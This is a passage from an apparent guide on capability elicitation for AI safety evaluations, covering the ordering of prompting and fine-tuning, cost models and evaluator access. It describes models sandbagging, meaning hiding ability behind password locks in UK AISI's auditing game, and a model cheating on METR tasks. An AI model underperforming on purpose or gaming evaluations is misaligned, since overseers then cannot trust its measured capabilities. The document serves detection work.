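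In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) combined automatic prompt optimisation with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. They tested the combination on three tasks and two models of about 8 billion parameters. In one task, HoVer, the model has to find the Wikipedia passages needed to check a claim. The interactions in the table are calculated from their scores.

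| | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over three tasks and two models | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 | −1.5 |
| HoVer, Llama 3.1 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 | +4.2 |
| HoVer, Qwen3 | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 | −8.2 |

On average, the gains from the two methods barely overlapped, but the models differed greatly. On HoVer, reinforcement learning added 0.7 points to Llama's score with the original prompt and 4.9 with the optimised one. It added 10.4 points to Qwen's score with the original prompt and 2.2 with the optimised one. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a weak model needs a better prompt to produce enough good attempts to learn from. Qwen may have produced enough with the original prompt. Llama's scores varied by a few points between runs, so it is less certain that the optimised prompt increased Llama's gain than that it reduced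 Qwen's.

An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that the interaction found in one model holds for another. UK AISI makes a similar point about elicitation in general, calling current methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks".

### Experiments that changed the order

Ziems and colleagues always optimised the prompt before training. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, had tried both orders with three small models on three tasks: HotPotQA, whose questions require two Wikipedia articles; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and Iris, which asks for a flower's species from its measurements. Each model learned from its own successful answers. The prompt step selected some of these answers as worked examples, and the fine-tuning step trained the model on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

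| Task | Model | Prompt only | Prompt, then fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then prompt | Prompt, fine-tuning, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Mistral 7B | 33.8 | 36.3 | 33.0 | 37.6 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 33.3 | 32.7 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 46.9 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 46.4 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 46.8 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 26.0 | 27.3 | 26.6 | 26.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 77.9 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 77.0 |
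| Iris | Mistral 7B | 57.3 | 30.7 | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 26.7 | – | 65.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 44.0 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

On HotPotQA and GSM8K, the two orders differ by at most 3.3 points, and neither consistently scores higher. Soylu and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" among the combined strategies.

On Iris, fine-tuning first scores about 35 points higher for both models that could do it. This probably has less to do with order than with how the fine-tuning worked. The researchers replaced the optimised prompt with the plain one in the training data. After prompt optimisation and then fine-tuning, Mistral scored 30.7%, close to the 29.3% it got from fine-tuning alone, so the benefit of the prompt had almost disappeared. A second round of prompt optimisation restored most of it. The test set also had only 50 flowers.

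The empty cell, for fine-tuning Llama 2 first on Iris, matters more for evaluators. With the plain prompt, the model scored 0% and produced too few correct answers to train on, so fine-tuning first was impossible. Optimising the prompt first produced enough correct answers. A weak starting point can therefore determine the order, regardless of which order scores better on average.

Soylu and colleagues also tested two rounds of the same method, a control that more evaluators should use. Two methods in sequence get more total effort than one, so without this control an evaluator could credit the second method with a gain that another round of the first would have produced. On Iris, two rounds of prompt optimisation gave Llama 3 a score of 82.0%, higher than any combination that included fine-tuning.

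In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. Their tasks included CodeIO, in which the model predicts the output of a Python function, and a harder version of HoVer. In their prompt optimiser, a separate language model reads failed attempts and proposes edits.

Optimising the prompt first raised the untrained model's score on the harder HoVer from 2.6% to 10.1%. But after reinforcement learning with this prompt, the model scored 19.3%, compared with 19.7% for reinforcement learning alone. On CodeIO, the corresponding scores were 41.5% and 41.4%. Training had apparently taught the model whatever the prompt provided. Giving prompt optimisation a much larger budget made no difference.

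Optimising the prompt after training worked better. In a separate set of tests, it raised the score from 16.4% to 19.3% on the harder HoVer and from 38.1% to 39.3% on CodeIO. The two HoVer results of 19.3% come from different test procedures, so they don't show that the two orders are equally good. Compared with training alone under the same procedure, optimising the prompt first didn't improve the HoVer score, while optimising it last added about 3 points.

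This seems to conflict with Ziems and colleagues, who found that optimising the prompt first gave a better final result than training alone. The amount of training may explain the difference. Ziems and colleagues used 36,000 attempts per training run, while Tiwari and colleagues used up to about 77,000 on the harder HoVer and about 280,000 on CodeIO. A good prompt gives the model a head start, which should matter less the longer training continues. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, evaluators with little time to train have more to gain from working on the prompt first.

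### Returning to earlier stages

A prompt that suits the original model may not suit the fine-tuned one. It might include warnings about mistakes the model no longer makes, or instructions for steps that now waste tokens. For example, the coding agent's prompt might include an instruction to list every file before starting. This helped when the agent kept missing files, but it wastes tokens once the agent has learned where to look through training.

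Tiwari and colleagues measured this mismatch with a model they had trained while repeatedly updating its prompt. On the harder HoVer benchmark, the trained model scored 21.2% with its own prompt, 17.9% with a prompt optimised for the original model, and 11.6% with the plain prompt. The older prompt still beat the plain one, but by about a third less than the model's own prompt did.

The mismatch had a larger effect on CodeIO. The trained model scored 43.1% with the prompt used in training but only 25.1% without it, below the 38.1% of a model trained with the plain prompt throughout. An evaluator who trained with one prompt and tested with another could easily conclude that the training had failed.

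This also complicates the two-by-two experiment. On the harder HoVer, the model trained with changing prompts scored 11.6% when tested with the plain prompt, while a model trained with the plain prompt scored 16.4%. Using one score rather than the other for "training only" changes the interaction by 4.8 points. To measure the effect of training alone, the evaluator should use 16.4%.

Alternating between revising prompts and training the model gave better results than either single pass. Tiwari and colleagues revised the prompts every six training steps and reached 22.9% on the harder HoVer and 43.7% on CodeIO, 2 to 3 points above training alone. Alternation scored 21.2%, compared with 19.3%, under the procedure they used for optimising the prompt after training.

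However, revising the prompts every six steps put 41.6% of all attempts into prompt optimisation. Revising every 48 steps reduced this to 6.0% but lowered the score by 2 to 3 points on both tasks. The researchers also tried revising the prompts only when the training reward stopped improving. This scored 20.6% on HoVer, the harder task, about 2 points less than revising every six steps, but it avoided most of the extra work and would be easier for an evaluator to manage.

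*VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) compared similar schedules for scaffolds, mostly by changing the agent's instructions and reusable skills. The researchers used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, and AutomationBench, which tests business tasks such as marketing and finance workflows. In the table, "checked" means they kept a revision only if it improved the score on a validation set with the current weights.

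| Procedure | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 32.1 | 50.3 |
| Scaffold only | 35.3 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 38.8 | 66.1 |
| Scaffold, then reinforcement learning | 40.7 | 65.4 |
| Alternating, unchecked revisions | 40.7 | 68.3 |
| Alternating, checked revisions | 45.3 | 75.2 |

On AutomationBench, improving the scaffold added 11 points by itself, but improving it before training gave a slightly lower score than training alone. By the formula above, the interaction is about −12 for that order, but about −2 if the score for "both" comes from alternation with checked revisions. The interaction therefore depends on the schedule as well as on the methods, and a report that gives the interaction should also give the schedule.

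The validation check seems to have been important. Of 44 proposed revisions, 17 lowered the validation score, although the optimiser had written each one in response to observed failures. One would have lowered the validation score on OfficeQA from 60.4% to 49.1%. An evaluator who goes back to revise an earlier stage could also make it worse, so they should test the old and new versions side by side on the current model.

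These results are less solid than the table suggests. Qi and colleagues tested one trained agent per procedure, on only 109 OfficeQA questions and 71 AutomationBench tasks, and a second training run might have produced a different ranking. The OfficeQA validation set had 53 questions, so two more correct answers would raise the score by 3.8 points. The agent selected for having the highest validation score, 60.4%, got 45.3% on the test set. Some of this gap probably comes from choosing the best of many noisy scores, as with the ten equally good prompts earlier. Each return to an earlier stage adds more such choices, which makes a separate final test set even more important.

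There are also good reasons to expect that returning to an earlier method will help. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes how a better scaffold produces cleaner runs to train on, and how the stronger model then encounters limitations of the scaffold that the weaker one never reached. For instance, a coding agent's test tool may time out on large projects. If the agent never finds the bug, it never runs the tests, so the evaluator can't notice the fault. After fine-tuning, the agent finds the bug but the tool fails, causing a spurious failure that was absent from the runs the evaluator read at the start.

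Training can also undo earlier work on the scaffold. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) warns that a scaffold tuned for one model fits how that model plans and acts, and that later training can disrupt this fit. The paper recommends correcting the model in situations the model reaches by itself instead of training it to imitate a stronger model's complete runs. An evaluator who has already tuned the scaffold should at least collect demonstrations in that scaffold.

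An evaluator who returns to prompting after a later step doesn't have to repeat all of it. After a repair, they can rerun the prompts that scored close to the best one, so it helps to keep them. After fine-tuning, they can compare the plain prompt, the current prompt and a revised one on the development set, then read a sample of the new failures. This usually takes little compute compared with the training. In the experiments by Ziems and colleagues, prompt optimisation took an average of 1.4 hours on one GPU, while reinforcement learning took 18.7 hours on two.

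### How well these findings apply to evaluation

These comparisons come from work on building better systems, but some of the findings should also apply to evaluations. Training needs some early successes whatever its purpose. A mismatch between the prompt and the weights will lower an evaluation score just as it lowers a product's performance.

A product team only needs the best final system, whereas an evaluator may also need to know what people with less access could achieve. Alternating between prompt changes and training makes this harder to see because the prompt and the weights change together. An evaluator using alternation should first record the best score from prompts and scaffolds on the original weights. Long alternating runs may also teach the model new skills, which goes beyond the "modest" training that counts as elicitation.

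Another limitation is that most of the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) used much larger models and found that evolving the prompts during reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-v3.1 scored 60.6% with the combined method and 56.3% with reinforcement learning alone. This supports working on both prompts and weights, but it doesn't show that alternating between them is better than doing one after the other. The tasks also gave models no obvious reason to refuse or fail deliberately. A model that is sandbagging may need a few demonstrations before prompts make any difference.

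There is very little direct evidence on how order affects capability evaluations. Of the experiments described here, only those by Soylu and colleagues and by Tiwari and colleagues put prompt optimisation both before and after training. They used small models and ordinary benchmarks, and their results differ on which order is best. The closest evidence from safety research concerns using demonstrations before rewards. None of these experiments tested whether repairing faults before choosing a prompt gives a higher final score. The case for doing so rests on arithmetic like the example of prompts A and B, which shows that the order can matter but not how often it does.

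## When to move to a costlier method

Evaluators usually start with the methods that take the least work, such as prompting, because they can stop as soon as one shows that the model has the dangerous ability they are looking for. This works well when those methods have a fair chance of success. If they are unlikely to succeed, the evaluator can spend most of a short testing period on prompts and have too little time left to train the model.

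### A simple cost model

Suppose an evaluator only needs to know whether a model can cross a danger threshold, such as solving half of a set of hacking tasks. Each method has a probability q of getting the model over the threshold and a cost c. The methods succeed or fail independently, and the evaluator stops when one succeeds.

In this invented example, prompting has a 20% chance of success and costs 1, while fine-tuning has a 60% chance and costs 10. An evaluator who starts with prompting always pays 1, and pays another 10 in the 80% of cases where prompting fails:

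1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9

An evaluator who starts with fine-tuning always pays 10, and pays another 1 in the 40% of cases where it fails:

10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4

The order of the methods changes the average cost, but the chance that at least one finds the capability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 68% either way.

For any two methods A and B, starting with A is cheaper when

c_A + (1 − q_A)c_B < c_B + (1 − q_B)c_A

which simplifies to q_A/c_A > q_B/c_B. The average cost is therefore lowest when the evaluator works in descending order of q/c, the chance of success per unit of cost. This also holds for longer lists, because swapping two neighbouring methods that are in the wrong order saves money without affecting the methods before or after them. Here the ratio is 0.2 for prompting and 0.06 for fine-tuning, so prompting should come first unless its chance of success is below 6%.

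Trying a cheap method first lowers the average cost when the method costs less than its chance of success times the expected cost of everything after it. Prompting costs 1 and has a 20% chance of avoiding fine-tuning, which costs 10, so trying prompts first lowers the average cost and also raises the chance of detection. Adding a new scaffold between the two, at a cost of 3 and with a 30% chance of success, would leave the average cost unchanged and raise the chance of detection to 78%.

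These savings arise only when some method gets the model over the threshold. If none does, prompting and fine-tuning cost 11 in total, whichever comes first, so a developer whose models rarely cross the threshold saves little by choosing the right order. Stopping at the first crossing also shows only whether the model can cross the threshold. An evaluator who wants to report what users could achieve with and without fine-tuning has to run both methods.

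A fixed budget can reverse the recommendation to start with prompting. With a budget of 10, an evaluator who starts with prompting has 9 left, which isn't enough for fine-tuning, so the chance of detection is only 20%. Going straight to fine-tuning uses the whole budget and gives a 60% chance. With a budget of 11, the evaluator can use both methods and should start with prompting. It therefore makes sense to choose the combination of methods within the budget that has the best chance of detection, then order them by q/c.

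Evaluators can easily spend too long on prompting without meaning to, because there is always another wording to try and each one seems to take little effort. An evaluator who plans to fine-tune should set aside the time and money for it before starting on the prompts.

### Where independence fails

In the example, each method's chance of success is independent of the others, but real methods are linked because they are all applied to the same model. If good prompts fail, the model may lack the ability, in which case modest fine-tuning is also less likely to help.

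To see how much this matters, imagine a 70% chance that the model has the ability, and that neither method can succeed without it. To keep the overall chances at 20% and 60%, prompting has to succeed in 2 out of 7 cases where the ability is there, and fine-tuning in 6 out of 7. If the methods are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.7 × (1 − 5/7 × 1/7) ≈ 63%

instead of 68%. Once prompting has failed, the chance that fine-tuning will succeed drops from 60% to about 54%. The average costs are still 9 and 10.4, because with two methods they depend only on how often the first one fails. So the independence assumption mainly makes the evaluator too optimistic about what the whole sequence will detect.

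An early method can also make a later one more effective. In the flower-classification experiment by Soylu, Potts and Khattab, for example, one model could not be trained before its prompt was improved, so the better prompt was worth more than its own q/c indicates.

Sandbagging has the opposite effect. A model that is sandbagging may do badly with every prompt and still improve a great deal after training, so failed prompts are weak evidence about whether training will work. An evaluator who strongly suspects sandbagging might give prompting a 2% chance of working instead of 20%. Prompting's ratio is then 0.02, below the 0.06 for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning should come first.

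Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, but the distance to the threshold is a useful guide. If the agent solves 47% of the tasks and the threshold is 50%, a clearer instruction could easily be enough. If it solves 10%, rewording the prompt is unlikely to add 40 points unless the agent has misunderstood the task or the required format. The evaluator can quickly check the transcripts for such a misunderstanding and, if there is none, move on to a better scaffold or to training.

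### UK AISI's auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of what evaluators can find with and without training the models. The test was an auditing game that UK AISI ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked and performed below their ability on some tests, while Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

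The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, using up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger model. Time the team spent preparing its methods beforehand didn't count towards these limits.

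The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging on at least one test.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the team had to give a sandbagging model a rating of at least 90% or a benign one at most 50%. Taylor and colleagues think this rule encouraged exaggerated ratings, and it probably explains the two ratings of 49%. By this standard, the team got one model right in phase one and two in phase two, slightly worse than random guessing would have done.

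#### Phase one

In phase one, the team based most of its judgements on prompting. It tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including some that had no obvious reason to help an honest model, such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. The results were misleading because the benign models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did, and the team concluded that Cedar was the only model it could confidently recommend deploying.

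More time on prompts probably wouldn't have solved this. Different benign models responded to different prompts, so the team's trusted comparison model was a poor guide to what a normal improvement looked like. The team also had too many combinations of prompt, model and test to repeat each one often enough for a reliable result.

The team found Yew's behaviour suspicious because it had expected a more capable model, but Yew was in effect a copy of the trusted model. Evaluators of a new model could easily make the same mistake, since they usually expect it to outperform the previous one.

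Phase one produced two useful clues. Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by 8 points, and the team estimated a 75% chance that Oak was sandbagging on them. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but the team didn't trust these scores enough to act on them.

#### Phase two

In phase two, the team relied mainly on single demonstrations. For each model and test, it took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task that the original model had struggled with, then trained the original model on it repeatedly. Cedar improved so much on so many tests that the team changed its mind about the model. Its gain on each test also matched quite closely how much it had been holding back. In experiments the researchers added after the game, one demonstration from the right test was enough to restore the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models.

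The gains are a less reliable measure of how much a model was hiding. The team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement on the test, which inflates the result just as reporting the best of many prompts does. Training Oak on a hacking demonstration later raised its score by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. Some benign models also improved, and Baobab's 10-point gain on the science questions kept the team suspicious of it.

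The team itself ran out of time before training any model on the hacking tasks or tic-tac-toe, and it never trained Yew at all. Instead, it took versions of Oak that it had trained on reasoning and programming and tried them on the hacking tasks. They did no better than before, so after phase two the team replaced its correct phase-one estimate for Oak on those tasks, 75%, with an incorrect one, 45%.

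Training on one test to reduce sandbagging on another worked for Cedar, whose hacking score rose by 17 points after it was trained on a single science question. Cedar sandbagged broadly, so removing the behaviour on one test also removed much of it on others. Oak sandbagged on one kind of task, and training on other tasks didn't remove it. If training on one test fails to raise a model's score on another, that is very weak evidence that the model is doing its best on the second test.

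Taylor and colleagues believe that the 35-point gain would have persuaded the team that Oak was sandbagging, and that training Yew would probably have persuaded them that it was not. That would have made four of the five classifications correct.

The time limit was tight because the team had to judge 21 combinations of model and test, which left less than four hours of phase two for each. The team could have used the results of phase one to decide where to train first. It had given seven of the 21 combinations at least a 75% chance of sandbagging, including Oak on the hacking tasks. But none of those seven involved Cedar, so an evaluator who trained only where the prompting results looked suspicious would have missed the model that was sandbagging most widely.

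It might have been better to train every model on one ordinary test, which could reveal broad sandbagging like Cedar's, and then train on the seven suspicious combinations. This would have taken at most twelve training runs instead of 21. That is easier to see in hindsight, though, and a model that sandbagged narrowly without arousing suspicion would still have gone undetected.

The kind of training also mattered. Taylor and colleagues tried training the models to comply with harmful requests, because this had restored hidden performance in other researchers' earlier work. The models stopped refusing, but none of them did better on the tests, and most scores got significantly worse. They note that the earlier studies often used training tasks much closer to the evaluation. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that removing a model's refusals also removes sandbagging.

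These results shouldn't be used as success rates in the cost model, because there was only one blue team, both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. The second phase also built on what the team had learned in the first, so the game doesn't show what 80 hours of training would have achieved without the earlier 160 hours. In a trial game with simpler models, 40 person-hours of reading transcripts and prompting were enough to catch one of two sandbagging models without accusing any of the benign ones. These methods can therefore work, but the main game shows that an evaluator can't count on them when a model has learned to hide its ability well.

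### Reasons to start training early

Suspected sandbagging is the strongest reason to train a model before finishing the prompt work. The suspicion might come from a score far below what the model achieves on similar tests, or from reasoning in which the model discusses whether to underperform.

The evaluator doesn't have to prove that the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues argue that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, because detection has to avoid flagging benign models, while elicitation only has to make sure that no model is left underperforming. For this reason, they recommend that developers look into training models on the same kind of task as the evaluation. Someone who only needs the capability score can accept an improvement whether it came from removing sandbagging or from fixing an ordinary weakness in the setup, but deciding whether to trust the model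 requires knowing which it was. A training gain alone isn't enough to determine that.

Training may also need to start early because the demonstrations, the scoring and, for an outside evaluator, access to a fine-tuning service all take time to arrange. Evaluators can do much of this before the model arrives, and the cost model then leaves the finished work out of the cost of fine-tuning. If preparation makes up half of the cost of 10, finishing it in advance leaves 5, so a budget of 10 during the testing period covers both prompting and fine-tuning.

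Another option is to run the two methods at the same time. If each unit of cost is one person's work for a day, prompting takes one day and fine-tuning takes ten. Doing one after the other can take 11 days, but two people working in parallel finish in ten at most. A ten-day deadline then allows the full 68% chance of detection. If prompting succeeds on the first day, the evaluator cancels the training and has wasted only one day's work on it. The average cost is

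0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 9.2

which is barely more than the 9 for prompting first. The disadvantage is that training starts before the evaluator has found the best prompt, so it will benefit less from the prompt work. Repairs to the tools and scoring should still come first.

An early trial can also show whether training is practical. Taylor and colleagues warn that reasoning models often develop their own style of reasoning, which demonstrations from another model could disrupt. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no ideal answers to demonstrate and nobody who can reliably score the model's attempts. The evaluator then has to hope that training on other tasks carries over, which it failed to do with Oak. If training proves impractical, finding out early leaves time to improve the scaffold instead.

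There are also good reasons to delay training. If the developer is still changing the model, an evaluator who trains early may have to train again on the final version. A broken tool can make a capable model look as if it is sandbagging, and reading a few transcripts to find the fault takes much less work than training. Unless access is about to end, it usually makes sense to spend the first day or two on repairs and obvious prompt improvements while colleagues prepare the training.

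### The time and access evaluators get

Outside evaluators often have too little time for any of this. Charnock and colleagues report that such evaluators typically get days rather than weeks of access, and sometimes none before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, lists examples from public documents. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong. According to the list, METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks in 2025, while UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

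Three days may be enough to run existing tests and fix obvious faults, but would leave little time to recover from a failed training run. Apollo Research had access to early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release but declined to provide a formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Declining was probably more useful than reporting a low score from a rushed evaluation, which readers could have mistaken for evidence of safety.

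In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their joint findings on OpenAI's o1 as preliminary and as a partial assessment of the model's capabilities at that time. METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one OpenAI released. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its report on the model to 31 January 2025, almost two months after the release. Further elicitation after a release can correct the public record and can still lead a developer to add safeguards, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

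METR's list contains fifteen evaluation reports up to September 2026, and the model's developer was a partner in twelve of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights. An evaluator can fine-tune such a model without the developer's permission and take as long as necessary, but once the weights are public, everyone else can fine-tune it too.

Evaluators of closed models are limited by access as well as time. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also provided the model's raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire and a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold. METR doesn't mention fine-tuning among the things it received. An evaluator who can't train the model can go no further than better scaffolds and longer runs, even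 if there is a good case for training.

Some of what METR received can partly make up for this. A model without safeguards gives evaluators an advantage over ordinary users, who will have far more time to find a prompt that works. A setup guide saves days of work on the scaffold. Information from the developer can also replace some elicitation, if the evaluator trusts it. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its assessment partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the model's expected capabilities. Relying on the developer in this way is sensible when time is short, but it makes the result less independent.

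Developers have some reason to be careful with fine-tuning access. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who have it could learn how to bring out harmful capabilities, and that leaks could help attackers. Supporting evaluators also takes staff time. A developer can reduce the security risk by letting evaluators fine-tune through an API that never gives them the weights.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest matching the level of access to the release. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while grey-box access would suit a significant jump in capability. They reserve white-box access, which includes fine-tuning, mainly for step changes and for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. But somebody has to judge the size of the jump before the full evaluation, probably from the developer's own benchmarks. If those benchmarks miss a capability,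 the outside evaluators may not get the access they need to find it.

### How much elicitation is enough

Developers' published policies commit them to elicitation more often than they explain how it is done. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve such policies and found that seven address elicitation (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) and five do not (those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA). The Future of Life Institute, however, found no description of how Meta carries out elicitation. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR examined.

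METR describes the common element as an intention to evaluate models without underestimating their full capabilities. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, aims elicitation at detecting the capability levels it defines as dangerous, which is a narrower goal and easier to act on. Evaluators need no further elicitation to show that a model far above the threshold has crossed it, but they need a lot for a model slightly below it. Such a goal doesn't specify how many failed attempts are enough to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

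The EU's code of practice sets a more demanding standard. It requires state-of-the-art methods and elicitation that matches what likely misusers could manage. This implies that an evaluator shouldn't stop at prompting if the relevant attackers could fine-tune the model. For outside evaluators, the passage that miclchen quotes calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, close to the month that METR hoped its own procedure would take. The code also asks that they be given "appropriate" access to the model, but according to Charnock and colleagues it doesn't explain what that means in practice.

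The cost model can provide a rough stopping rule if it includes the harm from missing a dangerous capability. Call this harm L, in the same units as the costs, and assume that finding the capability would prevent it. The next method is worth trying when

q × L > c

where q is now the chance that this method will succeed after all the earlier ones have failed. If fine-tuning costs 10 and has only a 2% chance of success at that point, it is still worth doing when L is more than 500. Nobody can put a precise figure on the harm from a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, but it could easily be thousands of times the cost of a training run. "It probably won't work" is therefore a poor reason to skip fine-tuning in such cases.

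The same rule supports stopping early when little depends on the result. Further elicitation has little value if the model is only slightly different from one the developer has already tested thoroughly, or if the developer will apply the strictest safeguards whatever the score. It also has little value for deciding on safeguards once a model has clearly crossed the threshold, unless it might also cross a higher one.

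Sometimes fixing the tasks helps an evaluation more than another elicitation method would. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. Excluding those runs gave an estimate of about 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR didn't regard any of its estimates as a robust measurement. Closing the loopholes would have been more useful than fine-tuning the model on the same tasks, which could have raised the score without making it easier to interpret and might have taught the model to cheat more.

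METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that it wasn't far ahead of its competitors. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about how likely a surprise is, and an evaluator would need further elicitation to check it. When a decision rests on such a judgement, the evaluator should state which methods they didn't try and whether the reason was cost, time or access. Readers can then tell whether a serious attempt at elicitation failed to reveal a capability or nobody had the chance to train the model.

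## Checking what the sequence missed or added

An evaluator can complete every stage and still report the wrong score. The score is too low if the model has an ability that no method brought out, and too high if the evaluator's work taught the model something new or some successes weren't genuine. The final transcripts may look normal in either case, so METR's guidelines recommend testing the elicitation procedure as well as the model.

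### Testing the procedure

METR suggests running the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4 and checking that the score matches reasonable expectations. A surprisingly low score points to a fault in the procedure, because people already know roughly what the reference model can do. METR planned to replace "reasonable expectations" with a specific number after a full trial, but the guidelines don't include one. A procedure that works on an old model can still fail on a new one, perhaps because the new one needs a much larger token budget to show what it can do.

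Evaluators can use a password-locked model to test whether the procedure can recover an ability that the model doesn't show. METR's standard is that the lock should make no difference to the final score, although METR doesn't treat this check as a firm requirement. Applying the standard means running the procedure on both the locked and the unlocked model, because training can raise a model's score above what it gets with the password alone. In UK AISI's auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that training Cedar on one demonstration always did so. Suppose a model scores 20% when locked and 50% with the password, and the procedure raises the locked model to 55% and the unlocked one to 65%. The lock still lowers the final score by 10 percentage points, even though the locked model now scores higher than it originally did with the password.

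Locked models have become a common way to compare elicitation methods. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used them in *The Elicitation Game* because researchers had sometimes found hidden abilities in real models long after release. Redwood Research points out that all such tests can check recovery only up to a level somebody has already observed. It thinks testing a few quite different kinds of lock would greatly reduce the concern that these models are artificial.

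METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to improve it significantly. They don't have to rule out every possibility, since a team that tried 100 strategies might find one that worked within a week. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score. It should start from the same weights and measure its final score on tasks neither team has used for tuning.

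A second team may fail to beat the first team's score because its tools are worse. When METR tried two open-source agents in 2024, both did noticeably worse than its own very simple agent with the same model. The second team's failure is most informative if the team has already done well with other models and builds its own scaffold, because any faults in a shared scaffold would affect both teams' results.

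METR's last check takes longer. The evaluator adds a safety margin to the score for later improvements, then compares the total with what people eventually achieve. METR's experiments with GPT-4 agents give some idea of how large the margin might be. Its own work on tools and prompts raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, with an uncertainty of about 6 points on each figure. If the two errors were independent, the real gain could be from about 0 to 16 points. A cautious evaluator whose model scored 44% would then add the full 16 points and plan for 60%, rather than add the measured 8 and plan for 52%.

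These numbers are a weak basis for a margin today. METR had chosen tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for its agents, which tends to exaggerate improvements. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's supervised service, so full access might have produced a larger gain. Evaluators would do better to measure recent gains on similar models and tasks. When they check the projection, they should keep the weights and tasks fixed, since further training by the developer may raise a newer version's score. If the same weights score 65% with a new scaffold, the margin was too small.

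### What zero successes prove

An agent that fails every run may seem to settle the matter, but the statistical conclusion is quite narrow. If the agent's chance of success in each run is p, it fails 100 independent runs with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

If a setup fails in all 100 runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so 300 runs without a success lower it to about 1%.

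Even a 2.95% success rate matters if an attacker can safely keep trying, because another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

The limit also assumes that the runs are independent, which repeated runs on the same task may not be. If the evaluator runs ten tasks ten times each, and each task gives the same result every time, the 100 runs contain only ten independent observations. The limit for tasks of that kind is then about 26%.

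More importantly, the calculation applies only to the setup the evaluator tested. In the flower-classification experiment by Soylu, Potts and Khattab, Llama 2 scored 0% with a plain prompt and 56.7% with an optimised one. Failing on 50 flowers would correctly put the limit for the plain prompt at about 6%, but that limit wouldn't apply to the optimised prompt. A thousand more failures with the plain prompt would lower the limit, but it would still apply only to that prompt.

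A broken setup can also produce 100 failures. METR recommends checking how the success rate changes with task difficulty. It should fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. If the agent fails easy tasks too, the elicitation probably has a problem. An evaluator who expects no successes on the dangerous tasks should therefore include some easier ones that need the same tools. Solving those would at least show that the agent can open files, run commands and submit an answer.

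### When failure can support an upper bound

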